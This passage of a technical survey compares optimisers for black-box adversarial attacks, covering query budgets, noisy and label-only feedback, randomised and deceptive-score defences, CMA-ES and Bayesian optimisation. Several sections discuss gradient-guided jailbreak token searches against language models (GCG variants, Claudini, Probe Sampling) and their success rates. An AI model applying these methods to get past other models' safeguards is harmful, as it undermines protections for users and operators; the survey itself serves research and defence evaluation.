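Most studies average the number of queries over successful attacks only. A method that fails on hard images can then appear to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a clear example when they attacked Inception v3 with an L2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Images not solved | Average queries, own successes | Median, own successes | Average queries, images all attacks solved | Median, images all attacks solved |
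|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 647 | 552 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 352 | 181 |

SimBA's average query count is lower because it leaves out the images SimBA failed to solve. On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all solved, Square Attack needed just over half as many queries as SimBA.

The same bias can favour Square Attack. In a test on 200 images, the attacks had a budget of 60,000 queries to make the model predict a particular wrong label. Square Attack averaged 19,794 queries, compared with 20,489 for Bandits and 30,576 for SimBA. But it failed on 33.5% of the images, while Bandits failed on 24.5% and SimBA on 25.5%, so its low average is weak evidence that it was the best of the three.

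Comparing methods only on images that all of them solved removes this bias but discards the hard images, which may matter most. Hansen and colleagues instead recommend dividing the total number of queries in all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. If each failed run in the first L2 test used its full 10,000 queries, this gives about 6,155 queries per success for SimBA and 1,864 for Square Attack.

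That measure depends heavily on when failing runs stop. SimBA makes no further progress once its perturbation reaches the size limit, because it cannot undo earlier steps. If it had stopped every failing run at 2,000 queries without losing any successes, its figure would have been about 1,750, slightly better than Square Attack's. The measure also equals the expected number of queries with restarts only if all images are equally hard, which they are not. A success curve that includes every image requires no assumption about when failing runs stop or whether images are equally hard.

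For a comparison to be fair, the methods must also have the same information. A newer attack called ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for Square Attack, but it had four surrogate models to guide it and Square Attack had none. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) gave Square Attack the same four models in *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks. They first tried adversarial images prepared on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack on the images for which that had failed. This combined attack averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

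### One long search or several short ones

A tester also has to decide how to divide the budget within a search. Several short runs explore more starting directions, but each may stop before it reaches anything good. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off with GCG, the gradient-guided token search, and two modified versions of it, I-GCG and GJO. The usual approach uses all 500 updates on one run. They instead made ten runs of 30 updates each from the same starting text, then continued from the best four results for another 50 updates each, which also totals 500.

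The usual way to choose between results is to take the text with the lowest average loss over the 20 training requests. In the broad search, Xiao and colleagues also change this rule. They first keep only the texts that reach a low enough loss on nearly as many requests as the best candidate does, then rank those texts by a mixture of their average loss and their loss on the hardest half of the requests. The table gives the average attack success rate on seven models that the search had not used. These averages are recalculated from the paper's results for each model, because its printed averages differ from the recalculated ones by up to five points.

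| Optimiser | One long run | Broad search, new rule picks the four | Broad search, new rule picks the final text | Broad search, new rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 52.7% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| I-GCG | 54.6% | 55.6% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| GJO | 58.8% | 58.7% | 66.0% | 73.5% |

When the final choice was still based on average loss, the broad search did little better than one long run. Most of the improvement came from the new rule for the final choice, although that rule needs several candidates to choose between. Breadth helped more clearly on the model used for the search, where success rose by 11 to 22 percentage points even when the final choice was based on average loss. No version used average loss at both stages, so the effect of breadth alone is unknown.

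With the total held at 500 updates, several starting runs generally beat one, and results often peaked at about ten. Beyond that, too little of the budget may remain to continue the best runs.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the broad search cut GCG's running time from 471 minutes to 195, with similar reductions for the other two optimisers. They attribute the reduction to the search's staged structure, but the same number of similar updates should take about the same time. Because they do not fully explain the difference, it is poor evidence that breadth itself saves time. Results for a second search model show the same pattern as the main results, but the paper labels their standard deviations as placeholders.

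### Queries, money and time

Counting queries makes sense when queries are the scarce resource. Hansen and colleagues prefer this to measuring processor time, which depends on the programming language, the machine and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care about total effort and recommend reporting running time as well.

In one test of transfer attacks, which prepare adversarial images on surrogate models and make no trial queries to the target, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of iterations. But each MIDI-FGSM iteration took about half as long, and MIDI-FGSM was ahead when both ran for 30 minutes per batch of images.

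Which of two query-based attacks is faster can depend on how long the target model takes to answer. Suppose random search needs 1,000 queries and almost no computation between them, while a method with a surrogate model needs 200 queries but takes one second to choose each. If the target answers in 0.05 seconds, random search takes 50 seconds and the surrogate method takes 210. If the target takes two seconds, random search needs about 33 minutes and the surrogate method needs 10. The two take equally long when each answer takes 0.25 seconds. If the service charges per query, the surrogate method may save money even when it is slower.

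Parallel computing also changes elapsed time. With 100 copies of a model, 1,000 blind samples take ten rounds, but 1,000 queries of accept-if-better search take 1,000 rounds because each candidate depends on the previous result. This matters less to a tester attacking many separate images, since the searches can run side by side.

Gideoni and colleagues' program searches show how much the unit of the budget can matter. With $20 per problem, their simple methods, which spread work over many processors more easily, took one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. When they counted programs instead of dollars, the simple methods' chances of matching ShinkaEvolve fell only slightly. The simple methods' advantage was therefore much larger in elapsed time than in result quality.

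### A protocol for comparing a new optimiser with random search

1. Name the scarce resource, such as queries, money or elapsed time, and use it as the main budget. Record the others too.
2. Give every method the same starting points, prior knowledge, surrogate models and limits on the input. If the new method uses extra information, build a version of random search that uses it as well.
3. Run two random baselines with the new method's own proposals where possible. Blind sampling shows how much the proposals achieve without feedback, and accept-if-better search shows how much the simplest use of feedback adds.
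4. Tune all methods on separate cases, with the same number of trials for each. Report the queries and computation spent on tuning or training.
5. Choose several budgets in advance, for example 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 queries. If a method's schedule depends on the budget, run it afresh at each one.
6. Run every method on the same cases, using current code instead of published figures. Repeat with several random seeds, and use more for hard targets. Square Attack's average, which hardly varied between seeds on ResNet-50, varied by 47 queries around 299 on an adversarially trained digit classifier.
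7. For each case, record the query at which the method first succeeds, or that it failed. Plot the share of all cases solved against queries on a logarithmic scale. If the objective has no natural point of success, set several target values before the test.
8. Compare the methods case by case. If one method alone solves 30 of 1,000 images and the other alone solves 12, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.8% of the time. With small samples, large differences can mean little. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none in 15.
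9. If scores are noisy, evaluate each method's chosen result again on fresh data before comparing them.

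## Noisy, coarse and restricted feedback

Random search uses scores only to decide which of two inputs is better. It can therefore work with noisy feedback, where the same input gets a different score each time, as long as each comparison is right more often than wrong, because the searcher can repeat the comparison until it is reliable. Repetition does not help with coarse feedback, where different inputs can share a score, because they will still share it however often they are scored.

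### From full scores to a single label

A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose "cat" leads "fox" by 10 logits, no other label matters, and the service rounds probabilities to two decimals. The service shows 1.00 for "cat" until the lead falls to about 5.3 logits, so the search gets no feedback while it removes nearly half of the lead. Rounding also hides small steps after that. A step that lowers the probability by 0.001 changes the second decimal only about one time in ten. A search that accepts only visible improvements rejects the other nine steps, and one that also accepts ties keeps small steps in the wrong direction.

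Some services return only the five most likely labels. An untargeted attacker loses little, because the correct label and its strongest rival are usually both on the list. A targeted attacker whose label ranks 200th can't tell whether a change to the image helps until that label enters the top five. The attacker can instead start from an image that already has the target label and move it gradually towards the original, keeping the target on the list.

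If the service returns only the top label, the objective is flat everywhere except where the label changes. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) replace this objective with the distance an image must move in a given direction before its label changes. This distance usually changes gradually with the direction, so a zeroth-order method can minimise it.

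To measure the distance, the attacker moves along the direction in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval containing the change. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original interval. Cheng and colleagues used random-direction gradient estimation with 20 directions per step, so at ten queries per distance, one step takes about 200 queries. Accept-if-better search could reject most new directions with a single query, by testing the image at the current best distance. If the label there is still correct, the new direction is almost certainly no better.

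On ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues' attack reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries. An earlier attack that moves randomly along the boundary reached 5.98 after 123,000, while a white-box attack reached 1.94. Later label-only attacks, including the Bayesian one by Shukla and colleagues, need far fewer queries, but *Random Logit Scaling* puts the usual number at thousands, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores.

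### How noise keeps lucky losers

Many models give noisy scores. For example, a language model usually draws its tokens at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

Suppose each score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation *σ*, and a candidate is truly worse than the current best by *d*. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2·*σ*, so the search wrongly accepts the candidate with probability

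Φ(−*d* / (√2·*σ*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the search averages *m* queries for each input, the probability falls to

Φ(−*d*·√*m* / (√2·*σ*)),

at *m* times the cost.

The table uses *σ* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.002. The last column is for a case in which one candidate in 20 is 0.002 better than the current best and the other 19 are 0.002 worse.

| Queries per input | Chance of accepting a worse candidate | Share of accepted changes that help |
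|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 10% |
| 100 | 7.9% | 38% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 88% |

With one query per input, 56% of comparisons are right, yet 94% of the accepted changes make the result worse, because bad candidates are so common that those accepted by mistake outnumber the good ones accepted. In this example, the search makes the result worse on average unless more than 95% of its comparisons are right, which takes about 136 queries per input.

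These figures assume that the search rescores its current best for every comparison. If it keeps the old score instead, a lucky score can block progress. The top scorer among 100 equally good candidates typically scores 2.5*σ* better than its true value, or 0.025 here, which is more than the gain from twelve true improvements. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) notes that a search can then stay stuck for a long time because every new candidate looks worse.

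However, re-evaluation can do more harm than good. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) proves this for a variant of the hidden-string puzzle in which the score is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. With probability *q*, the evaluator flips one random bit before scoring. A search that keeps its old scores needs at most about (1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)² steps for *n* bits. For 100 bits and a *q* of 10%, this bound is about 13,600 steps, compared with 10,000 without noise. A search that re-evaluates needs more steps than any polynomial in *n*, unless *q* shrinks roughly as fast as (log *n*)/*n*².

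When the first 50 of the 100 bits are correct, finding the next one takes about 100 tries. In that time, re-evaluation gives the current string about five falsely low scores, and each may cause the search to accept a much worse string. If the search instead keeps a stored score that is too high, it can recover by finding a string whose true score matches it, which is feasible here because the noise leaves many scores correct. Gaussian noise adds some error to every score, and the search may need many true improvements to match a score that is far too high.

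Another remedy is to keep several candidates, so that one poor candidate that scores well by chance does not replace everything the search has found. In simulations from *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026), heavy Gaussian noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but had much less effect on large ones.

### Agent programs chosen by luck

Gideoni and colleagues found that selection error harmed searches for agent programs. Each program combined up to ten language-model calls to answer a competition mathematics question. They compared ShinkaEvolve, the older system ADAS, and blind random sampling. Each search ran its programs three times on 30 questions and chose the one with the highest accuracy.

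On the following year's questions, the accuracy of all three winners fell by more than 10%. The new questions were probably harder, but the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers fell by only about 5%, and it beat all three winners. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winners ten times on the original questions, the winners were less accurate than they had first appeared in the searches. Blind sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared, with a 0.49 probability that one run of ShinkaEvolve's program would beat one run of blind sampling's.

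Luck can easily produce differences of this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a typical accuracy score to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 runs per question. With three runs, the standard deviation is therefore at least 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good programs would appear about five points better than it is.

Running every program 60 times would take a lot of compute, so the paper recommends testing in two stages. A search that runs every program three times, and the best fifth ten more times, averages five runs per program. With two-stage testing and a more robust way of comparing scores, blind sampling found a program that did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

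### Noise as a defence

A company that runs a model can deliberately add noise to its outputs to hinder attackers. An honest user needs one answer, and the right label usually leads by a wide margin, whereas an attacker depends on many small differences. If the company adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each probability, a top label that leads by 0.8 almost never changes. An attacker comparing two inputs whose probabilities for a label differ by 0.01 gets the order wrong 47% of the time. The noise also affects users with borderline inputs, because a lead of 0.1 is reversed 24% of the time. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows more noise when the model is more confident.

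Noise distorts gradient estimates most when the probing distance is short, because the slope formula divides by that distance. With a distance of 0.001, errors of 0.01 in the scores become an error of about 14 in the slope. A longer probe reduces this error but measures the local slope less accurately. In accept-if-better search, noise makes the attacker keep harmful changes and discard useful ones.

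In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of noise added to the input depends on its size relative to the attacker's steps. On ImageNet, with the noise added and 10,000 queries per image, NES, which estimates gradients using tiny probes, failed on 76% of images. SimBA, a random search with small steps, failed on 89%, while Square Attack, which takes large steps, failed on 35%. The comparison suggests that large steps protect random search from noise, although SimBA is a weaker attack even without the noise, failing on 28% of images on an undefended ResNet-50.

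Attackers can reduce the noise by averaging repeated queries, but this leaves fewer steps within the same budget. With the total still at 10,000 queries, averaging ten per point cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35% to 17% but raised NES's slightly, from 76% to 78%. Averaging also cannot fully undo noise in the input, because it gives the average score of many nearby images, which may differ from the score of the image itself.

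*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) compares several defences against Square Attack. The defence it proposes multiplies all the logits by the same random number, which changes the probabilities but never the order of the labels. The ImageNet columns below are for ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 columns are for ResNet-18 and allow 1,000 steps, so averaging ten queries per step uses up to ten times as many queries.

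| Defence | Accuracy lost, ImageNet (points) | Attack success, ImageNet | Attack success, CIFAR-10, one query per step | Attack success, CIFAR-10, ten per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.9 | 85.9% | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 2.1 | 75.5% | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Noise inside the network | 0.2 | 77.5% | 58.9% | 71.6% |
| Output noise | 2.2 | 87.8% | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.6% | 40.5% | 55.5% |
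| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 48.5% | 36.3% | 42.5% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every ImageNet image. The widest scaling range resisted averaging best, probably because it hides the scores as well as randomising them. About 99% of its multipliers exceed 10, and multiplying the logits by that much usually pushes the top probability close to 1. The scaling also makes the probabilities less reliable for users who depend on them. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

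Adding input noise can also make an adversarially trained model harder to attack. Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's averaging and step size, and found that noise raised Square Attack's failure rate against such an ImageNet model from 16% to 39%, but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%.

If noise can change the label, an attacker may succeed by trying again. An image that the classifier labels correctly 99% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one wrong label in 100 submissions. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor" and advise designers to avoid randomness where possible. When they reused the same random noise for every query, two of the three defences they studied were about as robust to white-box attacks as before, and the third kept about three quarters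 of its robustness. Those tests do not measure how much fresh noise slows a search that depends on scores.

Randomised defences are also hard to evaluate, because an attack may fail because it is faulty rather than because the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first checking that the attack succeeds with the randomness held fixed, then gradually restoring the randomness.

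### False scores without randomness

A defence can also give false scores that are the same every time, so averaging repeated queries does not remove the error. AAA, one such defence, divides the possible margins into intervals. Its linear version reverses the direction in which the score changes within each interval, so a slightly better adversarial image appears worse. In its sine version, this reversal covers only part of each interval. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck, but the attacker can change the acceptance rule.

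*Dashed Line Defense* tests this with Square Attack on a WideResNet-50, using 2,500 queries per image. Its own defence alternates between narrow bands where the score runs forwards and narrow bands where it runs backwards, so neither direction is reliable. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack.

| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
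| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction after repeated failures | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept worse scores, less often over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Reversing direction removed most of linear AAA's protection. Accepting some worse scores was the most successful rule against the dashed-line defence, but it is a poor choice against an undefended model. An attacker who does not know which defence is in place must therefore use queries to find out. The 60.9% is only the worst result among the rules the defence's designers tried.

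Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the model's own gradients to choose false probabilities whose slope points away from the true one, while keeping the top label the same. With 1,000 queries per image, this cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for sine AAA and 47.3% for random scaling. On the transformer ViT-B/16, sine AAA did better, with an attack success rate of 26.7% against 33.8% for their method.

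Most comparisons probably remain right even under this defence. For very small Gaussian steps, the share of wrong comparisons equals the angle between the false and true slopes divided by 180°. Across ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from about 25° to 84°, which implies that 14% to 47% of such comparisons would be wrong. Square Attack's steps are much larger, so the formula is only a rough guide to its errors.

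Javeri and colleagues also tried averaging and direction reversal on ViT-B/16. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images and direction reversal on 30.1%, both less often than ordinary Square Attack. Both were designed to defeat other defences, so an attack designed for this defence might do better. The false probabilities differed from the true ones by a total of 0.58 on average, roughly twice the distortion of AAA or random scaling and more than the limit of 0.5 that the researchers had set.

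### Withheld scores and query limits

A defence that changes the scores but preserves the top label has no effect on a label-only attack, which also remains possible if the service withholds scores. Both measures mainly force the attacker to use more queries, so they work best with a query limit. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 fits into one day. Cheng and colleagues' label-only attack would take about 71 days to make the 71,100 queries it used to reach an average distance of 6.98.

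A service can also look for attacks in its query history, since an attacker's queries resemble one another more than ordinary queries do. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, so the service must store and compare a much longer history.

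## When more elaborate optimisers pay off

Wasting information matters more when queries are limited, and accept-if-better search discards most of the information it collects. It doesn't record which directions have helped, predict the results of untried inputs, or use other models that resemble the target. More elaborate optimisers use some of this information. Whether that makes them more efficient depends on how much the information helps and how many queries or how much computation it takes to obtain.

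### Learning the shape of a valley

Random search steps equally in all directions, so it needs a number of queries proportional to *nQ*, the number of variables times the condition number. The *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES) learns to take longer steps along a valley than across it. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (2026) describes CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies.

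CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix, *C*, sets how far the steps typically reach in each direction. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains the procedure, which in simplified form is:

```
m ← a starting point;  σ ← a starting step length
C ← a matrix that treats all directions equally
repeat until the budget runs out:
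    draw λ candidates around m, with shape C and scale σ
    query them all and rank them
    for each of the best half: y ← (candidate − m) / σ
    C ← (1 − c)·C + c × weighted average of y·yᵀ
    m ← weighted average of the best half
    adjust σ
```

The matrix *y*·*y*ᵀ stretches the distribution along the step *y*. Steps along the valley floor do well more often than steps up its walls, so the distribution gradually lengthens along the valley. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so, like random search, it behaves the same if the objective is rescaled.

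The update measures each step from the old centre, *m*. On a steady slope, the best candidates lie downhill of *m*, so measuring from *m* lengthens later steps in that direction. Hansen contrasts this with a related algorithm that measures from the average of the selected candidates. The related algorithm captures only the spread among those candidates, which is smaller, so its steps shrink and the search can stop too early.

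A step and its opposite give the same *y*·*y*ᵀ, so this update is the same whether the search moves steadily in one direction or back and forth. The full version of CMA-ES therefore also adds up the recent movements of *m*, so that back-and-forth movements cancel, and stretches *C* along the total.

Suppose the objective has 20 variables and a condition number of 10,000, with one shallow direction and 19 steep ones, so the valley is 100 times as long as it is wide. According to the calculation used earlier for the round bowl, random search starting from the valley floor would need about 325,000 queries to halve the gap, even with the ideal step length.

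The covariance matrix for 20 variables has 210 distinct entries. With the right entries, CMA-ES searches the valley as if it were a round bowl, where random search would need only about 35 queries to halve the gap. At the learning rate Hansen recommends, roughly 63% of the matrix comes from the last *n*²/*μ*_eff rounds, where *μ*_eff is the effective number of selected candidates, usually about a quarter of *λ*. Each round takes *λ* queries, so renewing that much of the matrix takes about 4*n*² queries, or 1,600 here. Even if CMA-ES needs ten such renewals to learn the valley, it uses 16,000 queries, a twentieth of what random search needs to halve the gap once.

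The advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows. The table uses the same valley shape and rounds the results.

| Variables | Entries in the matrix | Queries for one renewal | Random search, queries per halving, *Q* = 10 | Random search, queries per halving, *Q* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 1,600 | 330 | 325,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 4 million | 17,000 | 17 million |
| 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.6 million | 2.6 billion |

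With 1,000 variables, learning the matrix is worthwhile in a very narrow valley but not in a mild one. For a full-size colour image it is impractical at any condition number, and storing the matrix alone takes about 45 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Attacks such as DFO-CMA therefore search over a limited number of tiles instead of individual pixels. Learning only a separate step length for each variable takes *n* numbers, but this works only if the valley runs parallel to the variables' axes.

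CMA-ES is also a local method. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* cites a 2024 proof that CMA-ES approaches the optimum at a steady rate on ellipsoidal functions, whose contours are stretched spheres. It then proves a similar result for evolution strategies near a local minimum of a more general function, which may have many other minima, including better ones.

### Few, expensive queries

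A search limited to a hundred queries cannot use 1,600 to learn a matrix. Bayesian optimisation is designed for this situation. It fits a surrogate model, often a *Gaussian process*, that predicts the objective at every untried input and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is lowest close to earlier queries. An acquisition rule then uses the predictions and their uncertainties to choose the next query.

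A common rule is *expected improvement*. If the best score so far is *f*\*, and the surrogate predicts a score of *m* with standard deviation *s*, the expected improvement is

(*f*\* − *m*)·Φ(*z*) + *s*·φ(*z*), where *z* = (*f*\* − *m*)/*s*.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. One untried setting has a predicted error of 9.8% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and another has 10.2% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.31 points, so the rule picks the second setting, although its predicted error is worse than the best so far. That setting could reduce the error much more, and a bad result would use up only one query.

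*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 conference. Sixty-five teams submitted optimisers for tuning standard machine-learning models on real datasets. Each optimiser had 128 evaluations per problem, in 16 rounds of eight, and the final ranking used 60 problems that the teams had never seen. A score of 0 means the optimiser did no better on average than one random guess, and 100 means it found the best known settings every time.

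The "random search" in the paper's title is blind random sampling. The organisers also tested several existing packages with their default settings, including an accept-if-better search and CMA-ES. The last column gives the number of blind samples needed to match each optimiser's mean score.

| Optimiser | Mean score | Median score | Equivalent blind samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 93.5 | 99.2 | 15,512 |
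| TuRBO and Scikit-Optimize combined | 92.9 | 98.6 | 12,089 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 98.9 | 2,756 |
| Scikit-Optimize | 88.1 | 96.1 | 2,114 |
| Accept-if-better search | 80.0 | 92.7 | 288 |
| CMA-ES | 78.7 | 95.3 | 220 |
| Blind sampling | 75.8 | 88.7 | 128 |

By this measure, the winner was 121 times as efficient as blind sampling, while accept-if-better search was 2.25 times as efficient. All of the top 20 teams used surrogate models. The comparison somewhat disadvantages accept-if-better search, which normally updates after every result but here had to propose eight candidates at once. It also used default settings, while the teams had three months to refine their entries.

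CMA-ES had a lower mean than accept-if-better search but a higher median, so it probably did well in most runs and badly in a few. Avoiding bad runs also mattered among the leaders. TuRBO, which fits its surrogate to a limited region around good results, nearly matched the winner's median but had a much lower mean. A team from NVIDIA took half of each batch from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, another Bayesian optimiser, and beat both by at least four points. Turner and colleagues suggest that each method made up for the other's failures on particular types of model. Every team in the top ten combined methods in some way.

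The extra computation was small by comparison. Each optimiser had up to 640 seconds per problem to choose its 128 evaluations. Even using all of that time, the winner would finish sooner than 15,512 blind samples if each evaluation took more than about 0.04 seconds. Training a model usually takes far longer than that.

Bayesian optimisation becomes less attractive as the number of queries or variables grows. Fitting a standard Gaussian process takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so going from 128 observations to 10,000 multiplies it by almost 500,000. In high dimensions, most untried inputs are far from every earlier query, so the surrogate can predict little about them. Even though the Bayesian image attack described earlier searched only coarse patterns, other methods overtook it when more queries were allowed.

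*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, similarly concludes from the competition that combinations of optimisers, and methods that learned from earlier problems, tended to beat single optimisers. Learning from earlier problems helped because optimisers could start from values that had worked for the same settings elsewhere. When the organisers reran the entries with the setting names visible, several teams could do this, and their scores rose substantially.

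A more recent test comes from *Claudini*, the study in which AI agents designed gradient-guided attacks on language models. The researchers used Optuna, a Bayesian tuning program, to adjust 25 existing attack algorithms on one Qwen model, with 100 trials for each. They then measured the 12 best on new targets and five models. Tuning improved average loss for nine of them and worsened it for three. ADC worsened most; its loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on the Qwen model but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. An efficient optimiser can overfit the cases used for tuning, so the chosen settings need testing on different ones.

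### Reusing earlier queries

A Gaussian process uses every earlier query but becomes slow after a few thousand. Methods that estimate gradients can reuse queries with much less computation, although the basic version discards its measurements after each step. It compares the scores at several random probes, *x* + *μu*, with the score at *x*, averages the resulting slopes and takes a step.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, change this in two ways. Their method, ZoAR, subtracts the average *b* of recent scores instead of the single score at *x*. It also keeps the queries from the last *N* rounds and uses them all in each new estimate, which is the average of

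(*y* − *b*)·*u*/*μ*

over the stored queries, where *y* is a query's score. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning. The paper proves that the basic method is equivalent to REINFORCE, the simple policy gradient method, applied to a task with a single action. Researchers in that field already subtract average rewards and reuse old experience to reduce noise.

With *K* queries per round, reuse bases each estimate on *NK* measurements while requiring only *K* new ones, and the random error falls accordingly. However, the older measurements describe the slope at points the search has since left. Those slopes are still nearly right if the search takes short steps, but if it takes long steps or keeps too many rounds, the estimate can point the wrong way. The paper's error bound has one term that shrinks as *N* grows and others that increase with *N* and the square of the step length.

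Qiu and colleagues tested ZoAR by attacking a small handwritten-digit classifier, using two rules for turning a gradient estimate into a step. The table gives the number of rounds before the attack succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Gradient estimate | ZO-AdaMM steps | R-AdaZO steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| Average score subtracted, no reuse | 3,260 | 1,240 |
| Average score subtracted, with reuse | 1,100 | 856 |

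The paper's headline speed-up of 5.92 times comes from the first column, which uses the weaker step rule. Subtracting the average accounts for a factor of about two, and reuse for a factor of about three. With the better step rule, the two changes together gave a speed-up of only 2.72 times, while switching to that rule alone made the basic method 2.8 times faster.

This test compares only methods that estimate gradients, so it doesn't show whether ZoAR would beat accept-if-better search. The proposal distribution might matter as much as reuse. On a different classifier, Square Attack gained about as much from changing squares instead of scattered pixels.

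### Learning from earlier problems

An optimiser can also learn from problems it has already solved. In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019) trained two small neural networks to run a gradient-estimating attack. One turns the estimated gradient into a step, and the other uses the previous estimate and step to set how widely to probe each pixel. The networks were trained on attacks against 100 images and tested on attacks against 100 new ones. On two collections of small images, they reached lower losses in fewer steps than three hand-designed optimisers that also estimated gradients.

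A learned proposal distribution can become too narrow and lead the search to a poor local optimum. Ruan and colleagues reduce this risk by using the learned distribution for about half of the rounds and ordinary Gaussian directions for the rest.

Training is the most demanding part of using a learned optimiser, because it needs the gradient of the objective at every practice step. If only queries are available, each gradient takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 for a handwritten digit. A single pass over 100 images, at 200 steps each, would take about 31 million queries. Anyone with their own model to practise on can avoid most of these queries by computing the gradients directly. A learned optimiser therefore suits someone who has such a model and many similar targets.

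### Directions from another model

An attacker can get a search direction without querying the target by computing the gradient of a surrogate, a separately trained model for the same task. The attacker then tries this direction on the target. In high dimensions, the surrogate gradient can be useful even if it poorly matches the target's true gradient. An estimate from *k* random directions in *n* dimensions typically has a squared cosine of *k*/*n* with the true gradient. For an image of 150,528 numbers, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 matches the true gradient's direction as well as an estimate from about 1,500 random directions.

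This helps explain why Square Attack needed so many fewer queries with surrogates in the comparison by Suya and colleagues. But if the two models rely on different features of an image, the cosine may be close to zero, in which case the surrogate doesn't help. For example, surrogates with ordinary training were of little use against adversarially trained classifiers.

A surrogate can also screen candidates. *Probe Sampling*, one of the attacks tested in *Claudini*, uses a small language model to decide which token swaps are worth measuring on the large one. With the same amount of computation, its average loss was 4.10, compared with 4.43 for GCG, the gradient-guided search it builds on. It beat GCG on four of the five models, but only slightly on some.

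Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, go further and replace the target model during the search. They studied small transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes, such as coin flips with an unknown bias. Such a model behaves roughly as if it assigned a probability to each possible process and updated those probabilities with every token. The method samples sequences from the model once to find out which processes it treats as likely, then searches for an input without querying the model again. The same samples work for any number of objectives.

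The new method clearly beat GCG on some tasks, mainly those with six-token inputs, but GCG did as well or better on others. The method depends on a short mathematical description of what the model has learned, which nobody has for a large language model.

### Predicted gradients

An attacker with the target's weights can compute the true gradient, but that takes a backward pass through the network. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* avoids the backward pass by predicting the gradient from the activity in one of the network's middle layers, using a linear formula fitted in advance. This saves computation, but it doesn't help an attacker who can only query the model, because such an attacker can't see that activity.

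The paper first tests attacks that change a prompt's embeddings directly, which is easier than finding real text. With a single step on the model Qwen3-4B, using predicted gradients instead of true ones lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. But each attempt was so much faster that successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. True gradients are better when the aim is to succeed on as many prompts as possible. With ten steps, they succeeded on 35.6% of prompts, compared with 3.9% for predicted gradients, probably because prediction errors accumulate.

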